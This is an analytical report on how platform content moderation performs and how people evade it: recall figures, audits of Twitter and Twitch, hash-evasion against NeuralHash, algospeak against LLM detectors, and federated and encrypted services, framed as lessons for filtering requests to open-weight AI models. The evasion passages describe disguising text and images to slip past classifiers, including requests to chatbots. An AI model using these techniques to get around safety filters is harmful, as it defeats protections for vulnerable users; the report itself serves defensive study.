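Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to its use of large language models to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events.

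Neither figure measures what share of the rule-breaking material the classifiers caught. A prevalence of 0.08% for nudity means that moderation prevented about 90% of views of nudity if nudity would otherwise have had 0.8% of all views, but only about 20% if it would have had 0.1%. To work out the share prevented, Meta would also need to estimate how many views the removed posts would have had.

Measured prevalence can also change because reviewers label content differently. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the sample. The increase of roughly 50% therefore may not reflect any change in what users saw. Meta has since begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. If that AI misses the same kinds of content as the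 AI that removes posts, that content could stay up without being counted.

### The recall figures in the EU reports

Recall directly measures how much violating content a classifier misses, and until recently platforms hardly ever published it. In early 2026 the largest platforms had to file EU transparency reports on a common template for the first time. Earlier reports used different formats and categories, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The template has fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues compiled what the platforms reported for the second half of 2025.

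| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The platforms in the table almost certainly measured different things. If they had measured the same thing, X would have the best classifiers in the industry and YouTube's would miss 99.85% of what they should catch.

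TikTok's recall of 93.8% equals the share of its removals that it made without human review. This suggests that TikTok divided the number of videos removed by software alone by the number it removed in total. If so, the figure leaves out videos that both software and people missed, so it isn't recall in the usual sense.

TikTok's reported accuracy of 91.8% supports the same conclusion. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. Harmless posts vastly outnumber harmful ones on a normal platform, which pushes accuracy close to 100%. With a precision of 97.6% and a recall of 93.8%, accuracy can be near 91.8% only if the data contain almost no harmless posts that the software correctly left up.

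Facebook seems to have made a more serious attempt to count what its systems miss. Its accuracy rounds to 100% although its recall is 52%, which is what we would expect if it had included the enormous number of harmless posts. The low recall also makes the company look bad, so it is unlikely to result from a flattering definition. If that figure is right, Facebook's automated systems catch about half of what they should. Human reviewers and user reports may catch some of the rest.

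YouTube's accuracy is 98.9%, even though its recall is almost zero. If around 1% of videos and comments broke the rules, a program that never flagged anything would be about as accurate, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a filter catches rare material. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for ads, which suggests that the two recall figures use different definitions.

X's high recall may partly reflect what it moderates. According to the Danish comparison, about 90% of the decisions X takes on its own initiative fall in a category covering illegal products, scams and fake accounts, and most of them concern fake accounts. High recall on fake accounts is little evidence of how well X detects threats or hate speech.

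The template also requires these figures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all of them. X gave figures for seven languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported them by country, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

### Tests by outsiders

Researchers can avoid the problem of definitions by labelling content themselves and then checking what the platform does with it. The largest such study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), examined Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. The researchers started from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022, each collected ten minutes after it was posted. They drew representative samples in eight languages, 540,000 tweets in total, and three trained native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's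 own policy on hateful conduct.

About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Users may have deleted some of these themselves, and only 8.6% of the hateful tweets came from accounts that Twitter had since suspended. Hateful tweets were at most about three percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable harmless ones. The gap was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Tweets that called for violence were about as likely to disappear as other hateful tweets.

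A low removal rate could mean that Twitter's classifiers were bad or that the company chose not to remove what they flagged. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers ran several open-source classifiers, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the labelled tweets. None had both high precision and high recall at any threshold. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hate but also flagged far too many tweets that weren't hateful. Performance was especially poor in non-European languages.

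The best classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at identifying which ones were hateful. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. But only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, so if Twitter had automatically removed the top 3.2%, only about 4.5% of the removed tweets would have been hateful. Many of the false alarms were crude or aggressive without attacking a protected group, and others quoted hateful language to discuss it.

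Models stronger than GPT-5.1 now exist and should make fewer of these errors. But Tonneau and colleagues found that even their trained annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, so some disagreement would remain with any classifier. They conclude that platforms should use the scores to decide what human moderators review first.

Researchers can also test a platform by posting prohibited material and seeing what gets through. This is ethically awkward on a public site, so *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) used closed channels on the streaming service Twitch, where nobody else could see the messages. The study tested AutoMod, a classifier that streamers can adjust, at its maximum setting. One bot posted more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets, a second recorded which ones appeared in the chat, and a third recorded which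 ones AutoMod had held back.

In an audit, Twitch's AutoMod flagged 22% of the hateful messages. On two datasets of implicit hate, which insults a group without using a slur, it flagged 6.8%. When the auditors added slurs to hateful messages that had got through, AutoMod caught every one. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or to express pride. AutoMod seems to have relied much more on particular words than on the meaning of messages, which caused both the misses and the false alarms.

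These results probably overstate how much hate gets through on Twitch. One of the datasets was designed to fool classifiers, and the messages were sent without the conversation that would normally surround them. AutoMod is also only one of the defences that someone posting this material in a real channel would have to get past. Some messages with severe slurs disappeared before reaching AutoMod, and Twitch banned the bots so often that the researchers had to create 30 developer accounts.

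The two studies measure different things, but both concern hate speech, which is among the hardest categories to classify. Twitter removed scams at a much higher rate, which suggests that it can do better where the rule is clearer or it has more reason to act.

### Reported hate speech that stays up

Platforms also leave up rule-breaking posts that users have reported. EU users can challenge these decisions through an independent dispute body. The largest source of evidence is Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The centre reviewed 1,433 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech, and found that in 1,006 of them (70%) the content broke the platform's own rules. The share ranged from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

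This 70% covers only posts that a user found, reported and, after being turned down, disputed at the centre, so it isn't a miss rate for hate speech, or even for reported hate speech. Few people would go through those steps for a post they thought was borderline. Many cases came in bulk from campaign groups that know the rules well. Three such groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. For digiQ, the Slovak group, the figure was 84%.

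Meta's own reviews cover a larger pool of complaints and overturn a much smaller share of decisions. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU who had reported ordinary Facebook posts complained to Meta about 1.94 million decisions to leave content up. Meta removed about 190,000 items as a result, or 10%. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of the Facebook decisions to leave content up that it reviewed. Part of the gap must come from differences in the cases each receives, since Meta's pool includes complaints from users who were merely annoyed by a rude comment. Part may also come from Meta reviewing its own decisions.

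Overall, the centre issued more than 10,200 decisions, but in 72% of them the platform hadn't supplied the content and the user won by default. The 70% figure excludes these defaults. Platforms don't have to follow the centre's decisions, and in most of the campaign groups' successful cases they rejected the decision or didn't respond.

Still, the disputes show what kinds of content get through. Most of digiQ's cases were in Slovak, and they included slurs and calls for violence against Roma people and other minorities. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, another group submitted hundreds of racist comments from Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and found that all 20 broke the rules. These were obvious cases, and someone had already reported them to the platform.

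### When one item in 10,000 is harmful

About three tweets in 1,000 were hateful in the Twitter sample. Requests for help with a serious crime probably make up a much smaller share of what people ask a general-purpose language model. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and a filter has 95% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, both of which would be very good by the standards of the independent tests. The table shows the results for a million requests.

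| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,095 | about 994,905 | 1,000,000 |

The filter's precision is 95 in 5,095, or about 1.9%, so it flags about 53 harmless requests for each dangerous one. To reach the 91% precision that Meta reports for Facebook, it could wrongly flag only about nine of the 999,900 harmless requests, a false-positive rate of roughly one in 100,000. Facebook's removals include a lot of spam, which is common and fairly easy to recognise, so its precision is weak evidence of how a filter would do on rare requests.

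Whether 1.9% is acceptable depends on what the filter does when it flags something. If it only blocks a reply, blocking is worthwhile whenever one dangerous answer would do more than 53 times as much harm as one needless block, which is clearly the case for instructions that could help someone kill many people. If the filter instead closed accounts or reported users to the police, about 98% of the people affected would be innocent, so an operator would need a further check before acting.

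A second classifier can provide that check. If it examined only the 5,095 flagged requests, kept 95% of the dangerous ones and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, about 90 dangerous and 50 harmless requests would remain flagged. Precision would rise to 64%, and recall would fall only to 90%. But the first classifier passes on the harmless requests that look most dangerous, so the second would probably clear fewer than 99% of them.

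The wrongful blocks would also fall on a small group of people. A request for a bread recipe is very unlikely to set off a filter for poisons, while a toxicology student's questions might do so regularly. If 2% of all requests concerned toxicology and accounted for all the false alarms, a filter with an overall false-positive rate of 0.5% would block a quarter of harmless toxicology questions. The Twitch test found a similar concentration, with harmless messages about minorities blocked far more often than other harmless messages would be.

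If Facebook halves the views that nudity gets, it removes about half of the problem. But one complete answer from a model to a dangerous request may be all that a determined person needs, and the five requests that got through in the example could include the one that mattered most.

An operator would also struggle to find those five by checking a random sample of its traffic. They are among about 995,000 unflagged requests, so a reviewer would have to read about 200,000, on average, to find one. Estimating recall to within a few percentage points would require reading many millions. In practice, the operator has to plant dangerous requests and count how many get through, as the researchers did on Twitch. The result then depends on whether the planted requests resemble the ones that real attackers would write.

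## How do people evade platform moderation, and what lets platforms respond?

A classifier's error rate can change within weeks, because some of the people whose posts it removes will try other ways to get them past it. Platforms can adapt too, largely because they run the service. They see every post, know which account sent it and can change their software at any time.

### How people get past classifiers

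In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. The broadcast had fewer than 200 views, but someone posted a link to a copy on another site, and people began uploading it again. Facebook hashed the original so that its software could block copies. In the first 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 others, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), by a Facebook vice-president.

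About one in five of the copies that Facebook found had therefore escaped its checks at upload. The company counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. A core group edited the video to defeat the matching, but many other people altered it unintentionally, for example by filming a television screen with a phone. A fingerprint that can match a cropped copy may fail to match a recording of a screen. Facebook added a system that compared soundtracks, which could catch visually altered versions that kept the original sound. Uploads continued for months, and by the end of September Facebook had removed 4.5 million items related to the attack, as Vice reported in *The Christchurch Terror Attack Video Is Still Spreading on Facebook*.

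Text is easier to disguise than video. Users on many platforms replace a banned word with a substitute that others will understand, which is known as algospeak. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues collected about two million chat messages from four games on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children that replaces blocked text with hash signs. They read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly blocked. These users often reworded, respelled or split up a message until its meaning got past the filter. The study chose people with many blocked messages, so it doesn't show how common such evasion is among ordinary players. But a small share of users accounted for most of the blocked messages.

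A message disguised so that software can't read it may also confuse its audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* by disguising 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways and to five degrees. They then tested whether language models could identify the misinformation and, in a separate test, recover the original words.

When GPT-4o-mini was used both to flag statements and to recover their meaning, it failed to flag half of them once they contained about three code words, but a single code word was enough to reduce the share it understood correctly to 40%. It could usually read altered spellings, but it still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the heaviest level of disguise. The study used models in place of human readers, and a community that has learned a code will read it far more easily than a stranger would.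 Someone who disguises a request to a chatbot faces a similar trade-off, because the disguise is useful only if the main model can still understand the request.

Other people move to formats that the platform checks less well. Communities that promote eating disorders use images and sounds that members recognise and text filters miss, according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026). Members of a terrorist organisation active in Syria and Iraq put links to propaganda in the comments under popular posts. Meta built a system to find these links, and it detected more than 100 web addresses across more than 10,000 comments and shares, according to the company's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). People can also evade moderation by using languages that few moderators speak, such as Maltese, or the non-European languages in which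 Tonneau and colleagues found classifiers especially weak.

One terrorist organisation kept returning to Meta's platforms with new accounts. Meta removed about 1,100 of its accounts, pages and other assets in December 2024 and another 4,300 in February 2025. Across 2025 and early 2026, Meta removed about 8,900 in total, roughly half of them after the February operation.

Some people prepare replacement accounts in advance. Meta disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, created mainly in Pakistan, which it believes someone was storing for later use in scams. A content classifier has little to assess in accounts that post almost nothing. Meta found these accounts partly because many had names that no Hindi speaker would choose, and because their registration data looked unusual.

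Making many attempts can also work, even when each one is crude. If a filter stops 99% of scam ads, someone who submits 1,000 will still get about ten through. Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. It also removed 10.9 million accounts associated with scam centres that year and, in the last quarter, 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook, according to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*.

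Those numbers cover only what Meta caught. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* cites an estimate from internal company documents that users were exposed to 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. That figure appears to count each time an ad was shown, while the removals count separate ads, so the two can't be combined to estimate recall.

### The response cycle

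Platforms respond to evasion by repeating a cycle. Staff detect a new pattern, label examples, update the classifier or hash list, apply the update to content already on the site, and remove the accounts responsible. Meta has done much of this with ads for "nudify" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people.

These ads were hard to detect because some advertisers used harmless pictures, so Meta's nudity classifier had nothing to detect. Others set up new web addresses when Meta blocked the old ones, according to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). User reports can reveal new tactics like these, but people often don't realise there is anything to report. People who donate to a fake animal charity, for instance, may never learn that it was fake.

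Outside groups can fill part of this gap. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian research centre, has "trusted flagger" status under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives it a formal way to report illegal content. Its reports led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Debunk.org estimates that those pages had run about 5.9 million ads.

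Once staff know what to look for, they need examples. For the nudify ads, Meta's specialists and outside experts extended the list of terms, phrases and emojis its systems look for. Rare events leave few examples to train on, which is partly why Facebook's classifier missed the Christchurch broadcast. Rosen also warned that if the software flagged thousands of video-game streams by mistake, reviewers could miss a real attack. The shortage of examples matters less now because large language models can often assess kinds of content they haven't seen before.

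Meta then built software to recognise nudify ads that contain no nudity, and used matching to find copies of known ads more quickly. An update like this can also help find older material. In a separate case, Meta blocked more than 10,000 web addresses scammers had created to imitate the parcel-delivery pages of Taiwanese convenience stores. It then searched its platforms for those addresses and found thousands more accounts and other assets promoting the same scam.

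An advertiser who loses one ad can post another, so the platform also has to find the accounts involved. Six investigations in 2025 led Meta to act against 771 Facebook users and 230 pages that had promoted nudify apps. According to Meta's *Security* page, the company takes down each hostile network as a whole, not piece by piece, which gives the remaining accounts less time to react. Investigators also turn their findings into automated rules. In 2025, for the first time, the automated systems developed from Meta's investigations of criminal networks removed more users than the investigations themselves.

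Meta removed more than 344,000 nudify ads between November 2025 and January 2026. In *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, the news site Indicator reports finding at least 11,336 more on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them. Just over half of the ads Indicator found (5,909) promoted domains or publishers that it had already documented and shared with Meta.

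A platform can respond badly to evasion even when it has everything it needs to respond well. Ads that reused a domain someone outside Meta had already reported to the company should have been the easiest to stop. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues that Meta has the technology to block such ads but would lose revenue. Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around moderation, but that is a poor explanation for ads that reused a known domain.

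An eventual removal rate also leaves out how long each ad ran. Suppose an advertiser spends $20 on a new account and web address, and the ad earns $5 an hour. The advertiser profits if the ad stays up for more than four hours, even if the platform removes every such ad by the next day. If the platform removed each one after an hour, the advertiser would lose $15 per attempt and might give up.

People who give up on one platform may move to another. Meta writes, "Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." The terrorist organisation returned to Facebook and Instagram partly because enforcement elsewhere had become tougher or changed. Physical scam operations also move. By the end of 2025, Meta was seeing very little activity from scam centres in Myanmar, where there had been civil conflict and pressure from governments, but centres in southern Cambodia had grown.

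### What the cycle depends on

A platform can run this cycle because it has:

- a classifier that adversaries can't inspect
- a service in which every item passes through that classifier
- logs of what people posted and did
- account identities that connect one action to another
- the power to update the classifier everywhere at once.

How far the developer of an open-weight model can copy the platforms depends on how many of these it keeps after release.

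People who can't inspect a classifier have to learn about it by trial and error, and each attempt takes time and may get their account banned. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found that three widely used image-matching systems held up fairly well when attackers couldn't see inside them and were limited in how many attempts they could make and how much they could distort the image. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) found that attackers with access to the inner workings of one of the three, Apple's NeuralHash, could evade it with only minor changes to an image, although it described the system as weak even without that access.

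A platform can't keep its classifier completely secret, because each blocked message reveals something about what it blocks. On Roblox, users can see from the hash signs which version of a message failed, then try another. But Roblox can count those attempts and respond to them. Someone with a private copy of the classifier could make as many attempts as they liked without the platform seeing any of them.

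On Facebook, a public post reaches other people only through Meta's servers, so its author can't opt out of the checks. If there were an unchecked route, the people moderation is meant to stop would have the most reason to use it. Some advertisers try to create one by cloaking, or showing harmless content to Meta's review system and something else to users. Other people move their targets off the platform. Meta describes a network of more than 2,000 accounts, mainly from Ghana and Nigeria, that found people on Facebook and Instagram and then directed them to outside websites, where Meta could neither see nor moderate what happened.

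Logs let staff search past activity for abuse they didn't know to look for at the time. They can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single post. For example, a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages posted AI-generated religious and political images, among other things, to find victims for gift-card fraud. Each post looked like ordinary junk, and users often had no reason to report it. But Meta's records showed that a small number of devices controlled a disproportionate number of the accounts, and that many of the posts contained coded strings, probably for tracking the campaign. Logs also supply new training examples and let the platform check whether an update worked.

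Account identities let a platform treat a user's twentieth blocked message differently from a newcomer's first. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that Roblox reserve slower, more capable models, possibly with human help, for users whom its filter has blocked many times. This would make careful checking practical, because a few users cause so much of the trouble. The platform can also suspend accounts, so users risk losing theirs when their attempts to evade the filter fail.

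An account is a weak form of identity if anyone can open another in a minute, so Meta also looks at devices, registration details and connections between accounts. It is also expanding identity checks on advertisers, and wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Occasionally, accounts can be traced to the people running them. In a joint operation in May 2026, Meta removed more than 1.4 million accounts, pages and groups linked to scams, and the information it shared contributed to 63 arrests by the Thai police.

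When Meta updates a classifier or adds a fingerprint to its list, the change applies to everyone's next post, so people who have learned the old version's weaknesses can't keep using it. Platforms can also share what they find with each other. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook gave other companies more than 800 versions of the video through an industry database (Sonderby, *Update on New Zealand*, 2019). Central control can spread mistakes quickly, as it did with Meta's bug in late 2025, but it also lets the company reverse a bad update for everyone.

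## What happens to moderation when a platform does not control the software?

Some services moderate without one or more of these powers. No single company runs all the servers on Mastodon or Bluesky, WhatsApp can't read its users' messages, and Apple once planned to put matching software on people's phones, where anyone with enough skill could reverse-engineer it. The developer of an open-weight model gives up more control than any of these services, but they are the closest comparisons among online platforms.

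### Mastodon

Mastodon is free software for running a social network on your own server. Whoever runs a server sets its rules and finds its moderators, who are usually volunteers. The servers exchange posts, so a user of one can follow people on thousands of others. Mastodon servers and others that run compatible software form a network called the fediverse. Administrators can delete posts from their own server or block another server entirely, but nobody can install a classifier on every server or remove a post from all of them.

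Thiel and DiResta (2023), in *Child Safety on Federated Social Media*, looked at what this meant for child sexual abuse material. Their team at the Stanford Internet Observatory ran images from public posts on 25 of the largest accessible Mastodon servers through PhotoDNA, Microsoft's hash-matching program. In two days they checked about 325,000 posts and found 112 matches with known abuse images, the first within about five minutes, according to We Distribute's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*. They also counted 1,930 uses of 20 hashtags associated with the trade in this material. Almost two-thirds of these were on posts with no image or video, which hash matching can't check. PhotoDNA finds only files already on its list, so the 112 matches are a minimum.

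Most of the matches came from one Japanese server. David Thiel, posting on Mastodon as det, later calculated that a well-known shared blocklist would have stopped 87% of the matches. The second-largest source was Mastodon's own flagship server, which is hard to block without losing contact with a large part of the network.

*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) describes how shared blocklists have spread widely among Mastodon servers. A blocklist protects users of the servers that adopt it, but the blocked servers keep operating, and their harmless posts are shut out too. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Common Abuses on Mastodon* notes that European and American servers often block Japanese ones entirely, because an administrator who blocks too little may be liable for illegal images. Thiel also found that servers that removed abusive posts didn't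 consistently tell the other servers that had received copies.

Scanning every server's images would deal with the problem more directly, but Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* points out that tools such as PhotoDNA were built for centrally managed services. The tools' owners vet applicants, and a volunteer who runs a small server may not qualify. If a popular post reaches 1,000 servers, each one may also send the same image to be checked.

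IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, tried to solve this with a shared scanner and reported the results in *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025). For 26 weeks, eight servers with about 450,000 accounts sent it the posts that their active users wrote or interacted with. The scanner compared 1.86 million media files with several databases, and a person reviewed the matches. IFTAS reported 80 files to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects such reports in the United States. It found only a handful of false positives, mostly from commercial databases.

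The pilot found about two files per 100,000 posts, compared with 34 matches per 100,000 in the Stanford study. Most of that gap probably comes from which servers were scanned. The eight in the pilot had volunteered, while the Stanford sample included the server with most of the matches. An administrator who tolerates abuse has no reason to sign up for a scanner, so a voluntary scanner tends to miss the servers where it is most needed. Some people had still opened accounts on the eight volunteer servers to sell abuse material, apparently believing that nobody on Mastodon could detect it.

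The scanner worked, but IFTAS couldn't pay for it. In *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work*, IFTAS budgeted $1.2 million for 2025/2026 if it kept the scanner, much of it for legal work and human review. It had no committed funding. In March 2025, IFTAS (2025) listed the services it was closing, including the scanner and a moderation service for Bluesky.

In July 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offered fediverse administrators a tool that blocks known child sexual abuse images, but it was unclear whether the tool would work with Mastodon or what small servers would pay, according to IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025). Mastodon (2026) now plans to provide a standard way for servers to connect to outside services, along with a working example of a content detector. The plan is part of a €614,000 project, according to FediForum's *Separating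 Moderation Tooling from Open Social Software* (2026). It should make scanning much easier to set up, but each administrator will still decide whether to use it.

### Bluesky

Bluesky resembles Twitter, but different organisations can run its parts. Hosting servers store users' posts, an index gathers the posts from all the servers, and an app displays them. Moderation works mainly through labels. Services called labellers tag posts as, for example, "rude" or "graphic media". The app then hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows it, depending on the label and the user's settings.

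Anyone can run a labeller on Bluesky. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) reports that community labellers issued 88.7% of all labels in April 2024, although only 36 of them had ever issued a label. A community labeller affects only the users who subscribe to it.

Bluesky builds its own labeller into its app. Users can add other labellers but can't remove Bluesky's, so anyone who objects to the company's decisions has to use a different app. Bluesky can also delete posts and accounts from its own hosting servers. It can't delete an account from an independent server, but it can hide the account in its own app. It couldn't notify the owners of such accounts until it began testing an in-app inbox on 30 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Bluesky app gains a moderation inbox that shows strikes against accounts*).

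The latest annual figures (Bluesky, 2026) cover 2025, when the network grew to 41.4 million users. Bluesky applied 16.49 million labels, 95% of them automatically, and took down 2.45 million accounts and pieces of content. It also sent 5,238 reports to NCMEC. In October 2025 it began to put replies that its software judged toxic behind an extra click, after which daily reports of anti-social behaviour fell by about 79%. The drop reflects reduced exposure more than a change in what users wrote, because the hidden replies stayed up and fewer users saw and could report them.

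Bluesky publishes its labels, so outsiders can check them without the company's help. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, judged 1,000 posts that the company had labelled in 2025 and another 1,000 chosen at random. They agreed that 83.7% of the labelled posts were harmful. The labelled sample contained roughly equal numbers of posts for each of nine labels, but most of the labels Bluesky applies are for pornography, and the company made no mistakes on those in the sample. If we weight each label by how often the company used it, the share judged harmful rises to about 95%.

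Recall was much lower, at 22%. Of the 27 random posts that the researchers judged harmful, only six had a label. With so few posts, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 10% to 40%. Software had probably applied all six labels, since they were for kinds of content that it normally handles, such as sexual images. It missed four other harmful posts of those kinds. The remaining 17 posts were of kinds that the company leaves mainly to human moderators, such as rudeness and threats. None had a label, as we'd expect, since moderators usually look only at what someone has reported.

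The company has also published the rules that turn an image classifier's scores into labels. When Singh and colleagues applied the published version to 336 labelled images, it flagged 93% of them. They used it to find out why the system missed content, but someone trying to evade the labeller could also use it to test images before posting them. The image classifier belongs to Hive, an outside vendor that sells access to it.

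A default can matter even when people can avoid it, as a case in Turkey suggests. In April 2025, on government orders, Bluesky hid 18 accounts and two posts from people in the country. It used a separate labeller that its official app applies to anyone with a Turkish internet address. Hof (2025), in *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation*, found no other app that did the same, so anyone in Turkey could see the accounts by switching apps. Hof still considered the censorship effective, because most people use the official app and few would bother to change.

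By contrast, almost all the other apps used Bluesky's main labeller. Apple and Google require moderation in the social media apps they distribute. Bluesky's labels are free, while building a replacement would be expensive.

*AT Moderation Architecture*, by the Bluesky engineer Bryan Newbold, describes a series of moderation measures, each harder to get round than the last. Users can turn off many labels in their settings. If a labeller calls for a post's removal, users may have to switch apps to see it. If Bluesky removes the post from its index, they need an app that uses someone else's index. For the worst material, Bluesky blocks the file on all its infrastructure. Newbold counts social effort as well as technical effort, because someone who builds a rival service also has to persuade other people to use it.

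Users also moderate for themselves by blocking accounts, which they do several orders of magnitude more often than the company takes anything down. But Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies?*, found that being blocked didn't make accounts less active or less popular. Everyone except the people who had blocked them could still read their posts.

Bluesky's newest design restores some central control. AT Protocol's *Moderation in Spaces*, published in November 2026, describes restricted groups where whoever controls access can remove posts and expel members.

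### WhatsApp

WhatsApp runs its own servers and makes its own app, but end-to-end encryption prevents it from reading users' messages. The sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the recipients' phones can unscramble it. A classifier on WhatsApp's servers couldn't read the messages, so the company relies on user reports, account behavior and the few kinds of data it can read.

When a WhatsApp user reports an account or group, the app sends the company up to five of the most recent messages the user received from it. This doesn't require breaking the encryption, because the user already has a readable copy. WhatsApp can then assess the messages much as Facebook assesses a reported post. Reports can catch harassment, scams and unwanted images, where at least one person in the conversation objects, but they are little use against people who willingly trade illegal images. IFTAS had the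 same worry about Mastodon's direct messages, because buyers of abuse material will never report them.

Behaviour can reveal an abusive account even if no user reports it. In a 2019 white paper, WhatsApp gave the example of an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering. The company was then banning about two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. More than three-quarters of the bans came without a recent user report, and about a fifth came at registration. These methods work well for spam because spammers have to send a lot of messages, but somebody who sends a single death threat behaves much like any other user.

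WhatsApp doesn't end-to-end encrypt profile photos, group names or group descriptions, so it can run hash matching and classifiers on them. It uses these checks and user reports to ban more than 300,000 accounts a month on suspicion of sharing child abuse material. People can avoid the checks by keeping their profiles innocuous, and the checks have also missed some people who didn't. In 2018 TechCrunch reported that two Israeli charities had found groups whose names openly advertised such material.

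WhatsApp made about 1.4 million reports to NCMEC in 2023, while Facebook made about 17.8 million. Encryption must account for some of the gap, but the gap doesn't measure how much WhatsApp misses, because people use the two services differently and many of Facebook's reports concern copies of the same images. In a survey of online services that Riana Pfefferkorn, then at Stanford, published in 2022, companies strongly agreed that automated scanning was the most useful way to find child abuse images, but they considered it much less useful for other kinds of abuse. If they're right, encryption weakens moderation most for child abuse images, where hash matching works best.

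WhatsApp can also slow the spread of a message without reading it. In April 2020 it limited messages that had already been forwarded many times to one new chat at a time, and it later reported a 70% fall in such messages. The app on the user's phone enforces the limit, and other programmers have released altered versions that remove it. WhatsApp bans accounts that use those versions, which it can do because even an altered app has to send messages through WhatsApp's servers.

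### Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple proposed scanning its customers' phones for child abuse images. The plan covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage service, so anyone who turned off iCloud Photos would have avoided the scan.

The phone would use NeuralHash, Apple's image-matching program, to check each photo against an encrypted list of fingerprints of known abuse images. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted result that neither the phone nor its owner could read. Apple could open the results only after an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at small copies of the matching photos and, if they showed abuse, report the account to NCMEC.

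Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to prevent false accusations. Suppose NeuralHash wrongly matches one innocent photo in a million and a customer has 100,000 photos. The chance of at least one false match is almost 10%, which would be too high if one match were enough to trigger a review. The chance of 30 false matches is practically zero. Apple put the risk of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

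That calculation applies only to accidental false matches, and outsiders soon showed that they could make them on purpose. Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in its phone software, and on 18 August 2021 a developer published a copy that ran on an ordinary computer. Within a day, someone had used it to make a picture that looked like grey noise but had the same fingerprint as a photo of a dog. An attacker who knew the fingerprints of some prohibited images could in principle have sent a victim 30 harmless-looking pictures that matched them.

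Apple replied that this wasn't the final version of NeuralHash, and that a second matching program, kept secret on its servers, would check the matches before any employee saw them. The second program would have helped against planted pictures but not against evasion, because an abuse image altered to get past NeuralHash would never have reached it. Apple couldn't keep NeuralHash secret too, since it had to run on the phone.

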